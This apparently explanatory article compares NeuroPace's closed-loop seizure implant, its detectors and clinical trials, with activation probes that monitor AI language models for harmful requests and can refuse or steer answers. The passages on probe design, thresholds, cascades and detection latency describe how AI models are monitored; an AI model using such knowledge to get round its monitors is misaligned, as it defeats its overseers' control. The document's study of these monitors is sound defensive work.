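# Closed-Loop Seizure Detection and Its Lessons for Systems That Monitor and Alter AI Model Activations

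## How a seizure implant and an activation monitor work

Responsive neurostimulation (RNS) is a treatment for epilepsy. A stimulator in the skull continuously records the brain's electrical activity. When it detects a pattern that a physician has chosen for the patient, it sends a short burst of current into the brain. The device in clinical use is NeuroPace's RNS System.

Some safety systems for AI language models have a similar design. A language model computes long lists of numbers while it processes text, and a small classifier can scan those numbers for signs of, for example, a request for help with a cyberattack. If the classifier's score passes a set level, the service can withhold or change the answer.

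A seizure implant and an activation monitor are both closed-loop systems. They measure something, use the measurement to decide whether to act, and their actions change what they measure next. An open-loop system runs on preset settings whatever happens. Most neurostimulators were still open-loop when Sun and Morrell reviewed the field in *Closed-loop Neurostimulation* (2014). The implant is worth comparing with the AI monitor because it has a much longer record, including a randomised trial and years of recordings from patients in daily life.

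### Focal seizures and why drugs often fail

A seizure is a sudden bout of abnormal electrical firing among nerve cells. The International League Against Epilepsy's current scheme, *Updated classification of epileptic seizures* (Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues, 2025), defines a focal seizure as one that originates in networks limited to one hemisphere. Each type of focal seizure starts from a consistent place and tends to spread along the same routes, sometimes into the other hemisphere. This regularity makes an implant practical, because a surgeon can put electrodes where the seizures begin.

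Patients' experiences vary a great deal. One example in the classification is a 22-year-old man who stays fully aware while the hair on his arms stands up and he feels flushed. Another is a 25-year-old woman who has an intense feeling that familiar music is playing, cannot make out what people around her are saying, and does not respond to touch. If the activity spreads to both hemispheres, the seizure can become a whole-body convulsion.

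The League's scheme covers only clinical seizures and leaves out events that appear solely in an electrical recording. The implant records only the brain's electrical activity, so it can detect an electrographic seizure (one visible in that activity) but not whether the patient felt or showed anything. A patient's seizure diary and the device's log therefore count different things.

Epilepsy treatment starts with drugs. *Antiseizure Medications in Development*, a 2026 review, puts the chance of seizure control at about 50% with the first drug, about 12% with the second and a few percent with each later one, leaving roughly a third of patients uncontrolled. Physicians conventionally call epilepsy drug-resistant after two suitable, tolerable and adequately dosed regimens have failed. The one-third figure describes clinic patients better than it describes everyone with epilepsy. *Epilepsy*,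 another 2026 review, cites a meta-analysis that found drug resistance in about 36% of patients in clinic samples but only 13.7% in community cohorts.

Nobody has settled why the drugs fail. *Advances in Multidimensional Molecular Mechanisms of Epilepsy and Precision Therapy Strategies* (2026) sets out several hypotheses, which may all be partly true:

- The molecules that the drugs act on, such as sodium channels, change so that the drugs work less well.
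- Transporter proteins pump the drugs back out of the diseased tissue.
- Repeated seizures reorganise the brain's networks into a circuit that sustains itself.
- Resistance reflects the overall severity of the disease and has no single molecular cause.

When seizures come from one well-defined area of the brain, surgery to remove that area is the most effective option. Surgery is often too dangerous, or impossible, when seizures start on both sides of the brain or in tissue the patient needs for functions such as speech or movement. *Epilepsy* describes RNS as especially useful for these patients. The usual aim is fewer seizures, because lasting freedom from them is uncommon with any approved stimulator.

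### The RNS System

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the RNS System in November 2013 for adults who have frequent and disabling seizures that start from no more than two sites and that at least two drugs have failed to control. NeuroPace has since tried to extend its use to a form of generalized epilepsy, in which seizures rapidly involve both sides of the brain. In July 2026, the FDA told the company that its application was not approvable in its current form and asked for more evidence, according to Quartr's *NeuroPace (NPCE) FDA announcement summary* (2026).

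The stimulator is a flat, curved titanium case containing a battery and electronics. A surgeon fits it into the skull, beneath the scalp, and connects it to one or two leads. A strip lead lies on the surface of the brain, and a depth lead goes into the tissue. Each lead has four electrodes. *Using vision transformers for electrographic seizure classification to aid physician review* (2025) notes that the same electrodes both sense and stimulate.

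The rest of the system sits outside the body. The physician changes the settings with a programmer, which was a laptop in 2013 and a tablet by 2021 (NeuroPace, 2021). At home, the patient holds a wand over the implant to collect its data, and a remote monitor uploads the data to a database the physician can review. In its patient manual, NeuroPace (2013) recommended collecting data at least once a day and uploading it at least once a week. Patients also get a magnet. Swiping it over the implant during a seizure makes the device store a recording, and holding it in place suspends stimulation.

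The same manual lists a 7% risk of infection after implantation and a 4.7% risk of bleeding in the brain or under the skull. The battery of the 2013 model lasted about two to three and a half years, and replacing it required another operation.

At first the implant only records. *Responsive Neurostimulation for Seizure Control* describes this as the period when the physician learns what seizures look like in that patient. The physician then chooses among three detection tools, adjusts them, and turns stimulation on. The settings can make the device respond to a fraction of a second of activity or wait for subtler changes that build over several seconds.

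Speed matters because the idea for the implant came from an effect that depends partly on timing. Before epilepsy surgery, doctors often stimulate the brain to map its functions, and the current sometimes sets off a run of seizure-like discharges. According to Sun and Morrell, Lesser and colleagues noticed that another brief burst could stop such a run. The burst worked best when it lasted half a second to a second, came within 4.5 seconds, and went to the same spot.

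In the clinical studies, the implant stimulated most patients 600 to 2,000 times a day, typically in bursts of 100 to 200 milliseconds that added up to less than five minutes a day. Hardly any of the detections that trigger stimulation can be full seizures. Physicians have typically programmed the device to respond to patterns that only sometimes develop into seizures, and the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) states that the RNS System is "not a seizure detection device".

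Sun and Morrell, who both worked for NeuroPace, show that a false detection does the patient little harm, so the physician can tolerate many of them. But they go too far in concluding that false positives are "not relevant" to this kind of stimulation because nobody can know which detections would have become seizures. Some detections are wrong on any definition. The FDA reports that radio-frequency tag readers, like those in shops and libraries, can create an artefact in the recording that triggers stimulation. Unneeded bursts also drain the battery, which can only be replaced through surgery.

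### Activations, probes and what happens when a probe fires

A language model processes and generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a list of numbers for it, often thousands long. These numbers are the model's activations. Most of them have no obvious meaning individually, but together they differ in regular ways between, for example, a request to write malware and a request for a recipe.

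A probe is a small classifier that learns such a difference. Developers collect examples with labels such as "harmful" and "harmless", run them through the model, save the activations and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. The simplest kind multiplies each activation value by a learned weight, adds up the results for each token and averages those sums to get a single score.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The team deliberately chose a task that is hard because such requests look very much like legitimate security work and somewhat like ordinary programming. Probes are attractive because they add little to the computing bill. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own small calculation, whereas having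 a second, equally capable model check every request could double the bill.

The best arrangement tested was a cascade with two thresholds. It lets low-scoring requests through, classifies high-scoring ones as harmful, and sends those in between to a larger model to check. The work informed probes that Google now runs in the public versions of Gemini.

Once a probe fires, the service can refuse before the model has written anything, cut an answer off partway, or send the exchange to a larger model or a human reviewer. It can also steer, which means changing the activations so that the model's next tokens are different.

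Steering is the closest equivalent to the implant's burst of current. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) uses the same engineering terms, likening prompting to open-loop control and citing a 2024 method by Cheng and Amo Alonso as an example of closed-loop control. That method moves the activations into a "safe" region at each step of writing. The altered activations shape the next token, and that token produces the activations that the system measures next. Refusing a request creates a much looser loop, because the exchange stops there and the refusal affects later measurements only if the user rewords the request and tries again.

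### The two systems side by side

| | RNS System | Activation monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal** | Brain activity at one or two leads, four electrodes each | The model's activations for each token |
| **Detector** | Simple measures of the signal's size and rhythm | A trained probe, sometimes backed by a larger model |
| **Threshold** | Adjusted for each patient | A cut-off score chosen on test examples; two cut-offs in a cascade |
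| **Action** | A brief burst of current | Stop, refuse, send for review or steer |
| **Who sets it** | The patient's physician | The company that runs the model |
| **Who pays for an error** | The patient, for misses and false alarms alike | Victims of misuse for a miss; a legitimate user for a false alarm |

The implant and the monitor differ most in the last two rows. Both kinds of implant error affect the same patient, whose physician can weigh them against each other and change the settings at the next visit. The monitor's two kinds of error affect different groups of people, and neither group chooses the threshold.

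### Why most alarms about a rare event are false

A service might handle a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. If its probe catches 95 of those, the probe's *recall* (called sensitivity in medicine) is 95%. If the probe also raises an alarm on 1% of the harmless requests, its *false-positive rate* is 1%.

The detector wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which is 9,999 false alarms a day. Adding the 95 real alarms brings the total to 10,094, so more than 99% of alarms are false.

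In general, if $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false-positive rate and $p$ the share of requests that are harmful, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

When $p$ is tiny, improving recall barely helps. Even if the probe caught all 100 harmful requests, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false-positive rate helps far more. At a rate of 0.1%, about 9% of alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the probe could raise only one false alarm per roughly 10,500 harmless requests.

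The same formula explains why a probe can look very good in testing. If half the test examples are harmful, 99% of the original probe's alarms are correct, even though its recall and false-positive rate haven't changed.

*Latency* is the delay between the start of an event and its detection, or the response to it. Suppose the model begins to give dangerous instructions at the 200th token of an answer and the monitor raises an alarm at the 240th. The latency is 40 tokens, and if the service displays text as the model writes it, the user has already seen them.

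The same arithmetic applies to the implant. The evidence behind its approval came from patients who averaged at least three disabling seizures a month. A patient who has exactly three and receives 600 stimulations a day gets about 18,000 stimulations a month. If each seizure accounts for one stimulation, one in 6,000 coincides with a disabling seizure. Nearly every detection is then false if the event is a seizure, but correct if the event is the pattern the physician chose. Neither definition can account for the seizures that stimulation prevented. A false-positive rate therefore means very little unless its author defines the event and states whether the rate is per token, per request or per day.

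### What the comparison asks

A search of preprints found no paper that compares seizure implants with activation monitors, though the analogy may already have appeared on blogs or forums, which the search did not cover. *Guiding Giants* (2025), a paper on lightweight controllers for steering, does cite a review of brain-sensing technologies for neurological disorders. The detailed comparison here is this reference's own, and no outside group has tested it.

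The comparison depends on four questions. How soon after an event begins does the system act, and is that soon enough to change the outcome? What are the consequences of a false alarm? How much does fitting a detector to one particular brain or model improve it? How well does the detector keep working after that brain or model changes?

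## What the implant computes and how quickly it can respond

The RNS System records four channels, each measuring the voltage between a pair of neighbouring electrodes on its leads, and samples each channel 250 times a second, as *Expert and deep learning model identification of iEEG seizures* describes. An amplifier boosts the signal, a converter turns it into numbers, and a detector uses them to decide whether to trigger the stimulator. *A Review of Microelectronic Systems and Circuit Techniques for Electrical Neural Recording* (Ranjandish and Schmid, 2020) lists these parts as the building blocks of any epilepsy-control implant. How fast the implant responds depends largely on how much signal the detector must collect before it decides.

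### The three detection tools

The *bandpass* tool detects rhythms. It cuts the signal at every peak and trough into pieces called half-waves. The height of a half-wave reflects the strength of the signal, and its duration reflects the frequency. In a rhythm of 10 cycles a second, for example, each half-wave lasts 50 milliseconds.

According to NeuroPace's *RNS® System User Manual* (2019), the physician sets the bandpass tool's minimum and maximum frequency, minimum amplitude and minimum duration. If the minimum duration is half a second, a 10 Hz rhythm must continue for ten half-waves before the device detects it. A lone spike supplies only one or two half-waves, so it doesn't trigger a detection. The tool is therefore a good choice for patients whose seizures always begin with the same rhythm.

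*Line length* is the average absolute change from one sample to the next:

$$LL = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|x_k - x_{k-1}\right|$$

Here $x_k$ is the voltage at sample $k$ and $N$ is the number of changes in the window. If four successive samples are 0, 2, −1 and 3, the absolute changes are 2, 3 and 4, and the line length is their average, 3. The manual compares the signal to a piece of string. Taller or more frequent waves use more string per second of recording.

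A single line-length value means little, because some brains and electrode positions produce larger signals than others. The device therefore compares the average line length over a short window with the average over a long window, which represents the background. Sun and Morrell give the available range as 128 milliseconds to 4 seconds for the short window and 4 seconds to 16 minutes for the long one. The device detects an event when the short average crosses a threshold, which the physician can set either as a fixed amount or relative to the background. NeuroPace describes windows of 1 to 4 seconds and 1 to 2 minutes as typical, with a typical threshold 37.5% to 100% above background. A relative threshold works well when the signal changes slowly. If the signal gradually doubles as a patient falls asleep, both averages rise together and the device does not detect an event.

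The *area* tool also compares a short window with a long one, but it averages the size of the signal regardless of its frequency. If a wave speeds up from 5 to 20 cycles a second and keeps the same height, its line length roughly quadruples but its area does not change.

Line length can also miss seizures that begin with fast but very small activity. If the waves become four times as frequent and a quarter as tall, the two changes cancel out and the line length stays about the same. A bandpass detector set to the new frequency could still catch the change.

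### Combining two channels

The physician chooses two of the four channels for detection and can apply up to two detectors to each, as *Artificial neural network trained on smartphone behavior can trace epileptiform activity* explains. The results can be combined with OR, which requires only one of the patterns, or with AND, which requires both.

Choosing between OR and AND affects recall, false alarms and speed. Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of seizures and fire falsely in 1% of harmless windows, and their errors are independent. OR would catch 99% of seizures and fire falsely in about 2% of harmless windows. AND would catch only 81% of seizures but fire falsely in only one harmless window in 10,000. OR responds as soon as the quicker detector fires, whereas AND waits for the slower one. Real errors are rarely independent, because electrical interference can reach both channels together,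 so AND usually reduces false alarms by less than in this example.

*Responsive Neurostimulation of the Anterior Thalamic Nuclei in Refractory Genetic Generalized Epilepsy* describes three patients with generalized epilepsy whose events came with a slow rhythm of 2 to 4 cycles a second in both the left and right thalamus. Their physicians used AND so that a slow rhythm on one side alone would not trigger stimulation.

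### What happens after a detection

Stimulation is either on or off, which engineers call "bang-bang" control. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2025) describes how the RNS System limits it. The device delivers one or two bursts, then checks the signal again. If the pattern is still there, it repeats the treatment, up to five treatments in total. It then waits for the pattern to end before treating a new one, so a detector stuck on can't stimulate the brain indefinitely. The physician also sets a maximum number of treated episodes per day.

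### Why a faster setting also fires on harmless spikes

A simple example shows what the length of the short window does. Suppose the background line length is 4, a seizure abruptly raises it to 12, and the threshold is 1.5 times background, or 6. When the seizure fills a fraction $q$ of the short window, the average over that window is

$$4(1-q) + 12q = 4 + 8q$$

The average reaches 6 when $q$ is one quarter, so a 128-millisecond window reaches the threshold after 32 milliseconds (eight samples) and a 4-second window reaches it after one second.

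People with epilepsy also have isolated spikes between seizures, many of them shorter than a tenth of a second. Suppose one lasts 60 milliseconds and also has a line length of 12.

| Short window | Time for the seizure to reach the threshold | Highest average during the spike | Does the spike trigger a detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 ms | 32 ms | 7.75 | Yes |
| 1 s | 250 ms | 4.48 | No |
| 4 s | 1 s | 4.12 | No |

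The spike takes up nearly half of the 128-millisecond window but only 1.5% of the 4-second one. To trigger the slow setting, a spike of the same duration would need a line length of about 137, more than 30 times the background. A patient with one ordinary spike a minute would get 1,440 detections a day from the fast setting and none from the slow one. Those detections are false if the implant is meant to respond only to seizures, but physicians sometimes program it to respond to spikes.

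For any window length $W$, background $B$, seizure level $S$ and threshold multiple $m$, the delay is

$$t = W\,\frac{(m-1)B}{S-B}$$

The same formula gives the shortest burst at level $S$ that will set off the detector. In this simplified model, halving the delay therefore also halves the shortest harmless burst that can cause a false alarm. For the example seizure, NeuroPace's typical settings give delays from about 0.19 seconds (a 1-second window and a 37.5% threshold) to 2 seconds (a 4-second window and a 100% threshold). The manual advises physicians to aim for early detection and accept the many extra detections that come with it.

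These figures are optimistic because real seizures often build up gradually. If the line length rises only to 7, the seizure has to fill two thirds of the window before the device detects it, and if the line length stays below 6, the device never detects the seizure.

The background window causes a different problem in long seizures. Suppose it covers two minutes and keeps updating. A minute into the seizure, half of the window is seizure activity, so the background average has risen to 8 and the threshold to 12. The seizure no longer exceeds the threshold, so the detection ends while the seizure continues.

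### Battery and processing limits

Line length needs very little computation. For each new sample, the device subtracts the previous sample, takes the absolute value, and updates two running averages. On two channels, this requires a few thousand operations a second, compared with hundreds of thousands for the neural networks described below.

That difference matters because the detector runs all the time. NeuroPace's battery estimates for an older model, the RNS-300M, are 3.91 years for a patient with 570 bursts a day and 4.26 years for one with 100 bursts of the same strength. Cutting stimulation by more than four fifths adds only about four months. Extending this trend to zero bursts suggests that roughly 90% of the typical patient's battery charge goes to functions that run constantly, such as sensing and detection. In the heaviest-use profile, with 1,330 stronger bursts a day, stimulation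 uses about 40% of the charge. For most patients, then, false detections drain little of the battery, but a detector that draws a lot of power could shorten its life considerably. Newer stimulators last a median of 10.8 years, according to *The Utility of Responsive Neurostimulation for the Treatment of Pediatric Drug-Resistant Epilepsy*, so an inefficient detector could take more years off their life than off the older model's.

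Sending the signal to a computer outside the body would not solve the problem. *A Comparison of Energy-Efficient Seizure Detectors for Implantable Neurostimulation Devices* (Manzouri, Zöllin and colleagues, 2022) cites a design in which computing features of the signal on the device took 2.1 microwatts, whereas transmitting the data by radio took 1,733. Extra power also turns into heat, which an implant must not pass on to surrounding tissue.

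### How learned detectors compare

A learned detector derives its rule from labelled recordings, whereas the RNS System uses a formula and a physician's settings. In *A Comparison of Machine Learning Classifiers for Energy-Efficient Implementation of Seizure Detection*, Manzouri, Heller and colleagues (2018) compared two learned detectors with line length on recordings from inside the skulls of 10 patients, containing 160 seizures. One was a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote on each second of signal. The other was a support vector machine, which finds a boundary between seizure and non-seizure examples. Both used ten features of the signal, including line length.

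The team scored each detector by the probability that it would rank a random segment of seizure activity above a random segment of ordinary activity. Guessing would score 0.5. With four channels, the support vector machine scored 0.98, the random forest 0.95 and line length 0.82. When only detections in the first 10 seconds of a seizure counted, the random forest scored highest, at 0.89, followed by the support vector machine at 0.84 and line length at 0.71.

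This shows that line length alone misses useful information, but the study was not a fair test of the implant. The researchers compared each second with the average for the surrounding hour, including the seizure, whereas the RNS System uses a moving background window. They also left out the bandpass and area tools, and no physician tuned the settings.

The 2022 comparison was larger, with 286 seizures from 40 patients. It used scalp electrodes arranged to mimic a different implant, whose electrodes lie under the scalp but outside the skull. The researchers compared a random forest with two neural networks: a convolutional network, which applies small filters to find patterns in the signal, and a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one sample to the next. All three used one second of signal from four channels. For each patient, the researchers trained the models on all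 but one seizure, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this until every seizure had been tested.

| Detector | Recall, mean | False detections per hour, median | Delay, median | Projected power, four channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 93% | 18.6 | 7.7 s | 33 µW |
| Convolutional network | 94% | 14.3 | 5.6 s | 243 µW |
| Recurrent network | 90% | 7.8 | 8.1 s | 272 µW |

The recall figures are lenient because a seizure counted as detected if the detector fired at any point during it. A detector firing at random 18.6 times an hour would catch about a quarter of one-minute seizures. The test also used only the hour around each seizure, so it provides little evidence of how the detector performs the rest of the time.

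The delays are much longer than those in the worked example, even though the detectors used one-second windows. Most of the delay must occur because seizures take several seconds to become distinct from other activity, at least when recorded through the skull. A shorter window would not remove this part of the delay.

Manzouri and colleagues criticise the RNS System for its many false detections, but their own detectors were not clearly better. They estimate from published stimulation times that the RNS System makes at least 354 detections a day, or about 15 an hour. Their convolutional network made nearly that many false detections, and their random forest made more. The figures are not directly comparable, because the RNS estimate includes all detections, many of which are intended. Even so, these results give no reason to expect that a learned detector would eliminate false alarms.

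Power consumption is a more serious concern. The researchers estimate that the whole RNS System uses roughly 40 microwatts in a patient who gets little stimulation. On the chip they tested, either neural network alone would use at least six times that much, yet they conclude that all three detectors would suit an implant. The calculations account for only a small part of the networks' power use. The recurrent network's arithmetic and memory access should take about 8 microwatts, but the chip's overheads raised the total to about 32 times that. A chip built for the task could have much lower overheads.

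### Detectors proposed in 2025 and 2026

Simple detectors remain competitive. *Real-Time Multi-Channel Epileptic Seizure Detection* (Vittimberga, Nicolini and Scotti, 2025) combines line length with the change in signal power from one sample to the next. The detector flags a channel if either measure is abnormal, and reports a seizure only if it flags enough channels in three consecutive one-second windows. A lone spike would rarely meet this requirement, but it adds three seconds to every detection.

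The method had a recall of 98.7% and an average delay of 3.37 seconds on scalp recordings, and a recall of 98.6% and an average delay of 7.84 seconds on recordings from inside the skull. These results match or beat those of many of the machine-learning methods in the team's comparison. However, the team reported on five patients chosen from each of the long-term collections, and set the thresholds separately for each patient. The voting also uses 20 or more channels, whereas the RNS System has four.

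Small differences in delay between such studies mean little, because experts disagree about when a seizure starts. Manzouri and colleagues note that expert judgements of the onset can differ by several seconds, and they counted a detection up to five seconds early as having no delay. Some delays in the 2025 study were negative. Experts can also disagree on whether a seizure occurred. *Seizure Detection Devices*, a 2025 review, reports that experts agreed on only 79% of the RNS recordings they examined.

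Researchers are now putting neural networks onto very low-power chips. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, describes a network that detects epileptic activity using less than a milliwatt. It is a spiking network, meaning its artificial neurons exchange brief pulses. Its power use is impressively low for a neural network, but a milliwatt is 25 times the rough estimate for the entire RNS System. *Rewiring the brain*, also from 2026, calls implantable devices of this kind early-stage. Its example, a chip called NET-TEN, can detect seizure-like activity but does not yet reliably distinguish seizures from the abnormal activity between them.

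*CLSP-REQA* (2026) proposes software that combines the estimated probability of a seizure with a score for signal quality, so that the stimulator can respond more cautiously to a high seizure probability when the recording is noisy. A loose connection and a seizure can both produce a large, jagged signal, and a fixed threshold on line length does not distinguish between them.

Other learned models run outside the body, where power is plentiful. The vision transformers mentioned earlier, trained on recordings from 274 RNS patients, help physicians review recordings. Another model in *Seizure Detection Devices* takes 90 seconds of signal at a time, which is fine for sorting stored recordings but far too slow to trigger a burst. Marks and colleagues suggest that such analysis could still improve the implant's simple detector by finding better settings for the physician to load onto the device.

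### Whether an earlier response helps the patient

All of these comparisons are open-loop, because they replay old recordings and the detector's decision changes nothing in the brain. They can show that one detector fires five seconds before another, but not what a burst of current at that moment would have done.

How much a fast response matters depends on how stimulation works, which remains unsettled. Lesser found that early bursts work best on discharges that doctors had triggered with electricity, but spontaneous seizures may behave differently. Marks and colleagues say that stimulation might cut seizures short, make later ones less likely, or both, and they note that the benefit in epilepsy can take weeks or months to appear. Manzouri and colleagues also question how much of the benefit comes from stopping seizures.

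An eight-second delay could waste much of the effect of stimulation if it works mainly by interrupting seizures. The delay may hardly matter if stimulation works mainly by making the brain less prone to seizures over time, in which case some of the "false" detections may be part of the treatment. Finding out which explanation is right would take a trial that gave similar patients the same amount of stimulation, early in one group and late in the other, and compared their seizure counts.

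## Clinical trials of responsive stimulation

The RNS System's two main randomised trials compared stimulation with no stimulation. Neither compared groups that received the same amount of current at different times, so the trials can show whether the treatment works but not how much its timing contributes. The direct evidence on timing comes from earlier, much smaller experiments.

### Bedside experiments

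In 1954, Penfield and Jasper reported that stimulating the brain's surface sometimes flattened nearby electrical activity, including spontaneous epileptic discharges. Sun and Morrell call this the earliest report of electrical stimulation as a treatment for human seizures.

The original argument for a fast, local implant is Lesser's finding that bursts of stimulation worked best against *afterdischarges*, the discharges that brain mapping provokes, when given within 4.5 seconds and at the same site. This may partly reflect a selection effect. Many afterdischarges stop on their own, so doctors can give late bursts only to those that persist. Late bursts may have looked less effective because these discharges were the hardest to stop.

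Two teams then tested automatic systems that were too large to implant. Peters and colleagues built a bedside machine that detected seizures and responded with electrical current. They tested it in eight patients who had temporary electrodes in their brains before possible surgery. Four patients received current where their seizures began, and their seizures fell by an average of 55.5%, with at least a halving in three of them. The other four received it in the anterior thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and their seizures fell by an average of 40.8%, with at least a halving in one. Kossoff and colleagues tried an external stimulator in four more patients, and it appeared to reduce clinical seizures and suppress electrographic ones.

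These results justified building an implant, but not much more. Groups of four are too small to show which site is better. Hospitals also often reduce patients' drugs during this kind of monitoring to record seizures, so seizure rates can change from day to day for reasons unrelated to the stimulation.

### The pivotal trial

After a feasibility study in 65 patients, NeuroPace ran the *pivotal* trial, the one intended to support approval. NeuroPace's *RNS® System Clinical Summary* (2020) describes the trial's design and results. The 191 patients were 35 years old on average and had had epilepsy for about 20 years. They had a median of 9.7 disabling seizures a month, but some had more than 300.

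Every patient received the implant. Four weeks later, researchers randomly assigned 97 of them to stimulation and 94 to a *sham* group, whose implants delivered no current. Physicians had four weeks to adjust the stimulation before a 12-week blinded comparison began. Neither the patients nor the physicians who recorded their seizures knew who was receiving stimulation. A separate physician, who did know, programmed the devices. The blinded comparison ended at week 20, and everyone could then have stimulation.

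NeuroPace and others usually quote a 37.9% reduction in seizures with stimulation, against 17.3% with sham (p = 0.012). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if stimulation had no effect. For a patient who starts with 30 seizures a month, the model predicts about 11 fewer with stimulation and 5 fewer with sham. Stimulation therefore reduced seizures by about a quarter relative to sham.

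NeuroPace obtained these figures from a statistical model adopted after the planned one had failed. The planned model assumed that daily seizure counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Real counts varied far more than that, both between patients and from one day to the next. The analysts got p < 0.0001 when they calculated the uncertainty from the Poisson assumption, but p = 0.15 when they calculated it from the actual scatter in the data. The second value is more believable because it does not depend on the failed assumption, and it is well above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

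The replacement model used monthly totals and a negative binomial distribution, which allows the variance to exceed the mean. It also adjusted for where the seizures began, how many sites they came from and whether the patient had already had epilepsy surgery. With this model, both ways of calculating the uncertainty gave a significant result. The changes are sensible, and the trial's designers had already used the same three patient characteristics to balance the groups. But the company did not correct for having run more than one analysis, so p = 0.012 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Sun and Morrell write that the trial met its primary endpoint, the main outcome named in advance, but it would be more accurate to say that it did so under a revised analysis.

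None of the four secondary endpoints showed a significant difference:

| Outcome over the 12 blinded weeks | Stimulation | Sham | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whose seizures at least halved | 29% | 27% | 0.73 |
| Change in mean seizures per month | −11.4 | −5.3 | 0.24 |
| Change in days with seizures | −19% | −18% | 0.95 |
| Change in seizure severity score | −4.7 | −5.9 | 0.57 |

The result in the top row is the most disappointing. The planners sized the trial expecting seizures to halve in 40% of stimulated patients and 20% of sham patients. The result for days with seizures is also hard to reconcile with the main result. Stimulation might have reduced the number of seizures in each cluster without giving patients more seizure-free days, but an effect that was weak or partly due to chance would produce much the same results.

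### Why patients improved without stimulation

The median changes from each patient's rate before surgery show how much happened without any current:

| Month after surgery | Stimulation group | Sham group |
|---|---|---|
| First (no stimulation in either group) | −33% | −30% |
| Second (physicians adjust stimulation) | −28% | −22% |
| Third (blinded comparison) | −27% | −32% |
| Fourth (blinded comparison) | −36% | −25% |
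| Fifth (blinded comparison) | −34% | −19% |

Seizures fell by nearly a third before anyone had received stimulation. NeuroPace lists several possible causes without claiming to know which is right. The operation, the anaesthetic or the presence of the electrodes might have temporarily reduced seizures. Patients may also have improved because they expected to. Another possible cause is *regression to the mean*, since people tend to join a trial when their seizures are unusually frequent, and the frequency then drifts back to its usual rate.

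The sham group's improvement shrank from 32% in the third month to 19% in the fifth. This fits a temporary effect of surgery or expectation better than regression to the mean, which should not fade, so regression probably isn't the whole explanation. However, monthly figures are noisy, and this trend covers only three months.

Without the sham group, these data would be easy to misread. Over the whole blinded period, the median stimulated patient had 28% fewer seizures than before surgery, a smaller improvement than the same group had in the first month after surgery, when the stimulator was off. A reader who compared the blinded period only with the months before surgery could credit stimulation with the entire 28%, while one who compared it with the first month could conclude that stimulation made things worse.

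The same caution applies to the results after week 20, when the sham patients could first receive stimulation. NeuroPace describes "an immediate reduction in seizure frequency". The sham group's average fell from 30.4 to 28.0 seizures a month, but the change varied so much among the 91 patients that its standard error was about 2.9, larger than the change itself. Sun and Morrell report median reductions of 44% after one year and 53% after two. By then there was no control group, and fewer than half of the patients had kept their drugs unchanged. The follow-up in *Nine-year prospective efficacy and safety of brain-responsive neurostimulation for focal epilepsy* (Nair, Laxer and colleagues, 2020) was also uncontrolled.

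### Safety and the manufacturer's role

NeuroPace reports that 12% of the pivotal trial's patients had a serious adverse event in the first four weeks after surgery, and 18.3% had one within 12 weeks. These figures include all serious events, whether or not the device caused them. Five patients had infections at the implant site in the first month, and three had bleeding inside the skull, without neurological consequences. Both overall rates were below the limits the company had set from published results for similar operations.

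During the blinded comparison, four stimulated patients and five sham patients had a serious event, so the current itself caused no obvious short-term harm. Rare harms could still have gone unnoticed, because a complication with a 1% risk has more than a one-in-three chance of not appearing among 97 patients. The sham comparison also does not measure the risks of surgery, since both groups had the operation.

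NeuroPace sponsored the trial, and its employees wrote several accounts of it, including Sun and Morrell's review. The company also funded the long-term follow-up, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The FDA provided the main outside check. According to Innolitics' *NEUROPACE RNS SYSTEM*, which reproduces the agency's summary, an advisory panel made its recommendation in February 2013, about nine months before approval. The company's own document does report the failed analysis and all the missed secondary endpoints.

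### NAUTILUS and generalized epilepsy

NAUTILUS tested the same device in idiopathic generalized epilepsy, in which seizures have no single starting point that a surgeon could treat. Surgeons placed leads in the left and right centromedian nuclei, part of the thalamus. Uysal, Landazuri and colleagues (2026), in *Responsive Stimulation of the Thalamus for Idiopathic Generalized Epilepsy*, describe 87 patients with drug-resistant convulsive seizures at 23 US centres. A month after surgery, the researchers assigned 44 to stimulation and 43 to sham stimulation.

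The primary endpoint was the time until a patient's second convulsive seizure, counted from three months after surgery. After that seizure, a patient in the sham group could start receiving stimulation, which spared people with dangerous seizures a long wait without treatment.

The trial missed this endpoint. The median time to a second seizure was 76 days with stimulation and 67 days with sham (p = 0.67), according to NeuroPace's *Preliminary Safety and Effectiveness of RNS® System Responsive Thalamic Stimulation* (2025). The estimated rate of reaching a second seizure was 11% lower with stimulation, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 47% lower to 50% higher, so the result is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm.

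NeuroPace blames the analysis, partly because patients' seizure rates before surgery ranged from 0.5 to 24.1 a month. Differences this large can easily obscure the device's effect on this endpoint. A patient who averages 20 convulsions a month has the second one after about three days, and halving the rate delays it by only three more. A patient who averages one a month has the second after about two months, even without treatment.

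The company again used a negative binomial model of monthly seizure counts. The poster, which left out five patients who had not met the entry criteria, reported a 62% reduction in seizures with stimulation, 27% better than sham in relative terms (p = 0.011). In the published paper, Uysal and colleagues report reductions of 61% with stimulation and 49% with sham (p = 0.030). An earlier announcement, covered by Medical Device Network, had emphasised a significant result in patients who had fewer seizures at the start. Each of these analyses is defensible, but the freedom to choose among them makes a small p-value weaker evidence. NeuroPace had also encountered highly variable seizure counts in the pivotal trial more than a decade earlier, so the problem was foreseeable.

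The later analysis could also understate how well stimulation works. It kept patients in their original groups for the full nine months of evaluation, although half of the sham patients had become eligible for stimulation by day 67. The 49% reduction in the "sham" group may therefore include months of real treatment. The revised analyses of both trials put the advantage over sham at about a quarter, which is somewhat encouraging, but a new trial that specified this analysis in advance would be much better evidence.

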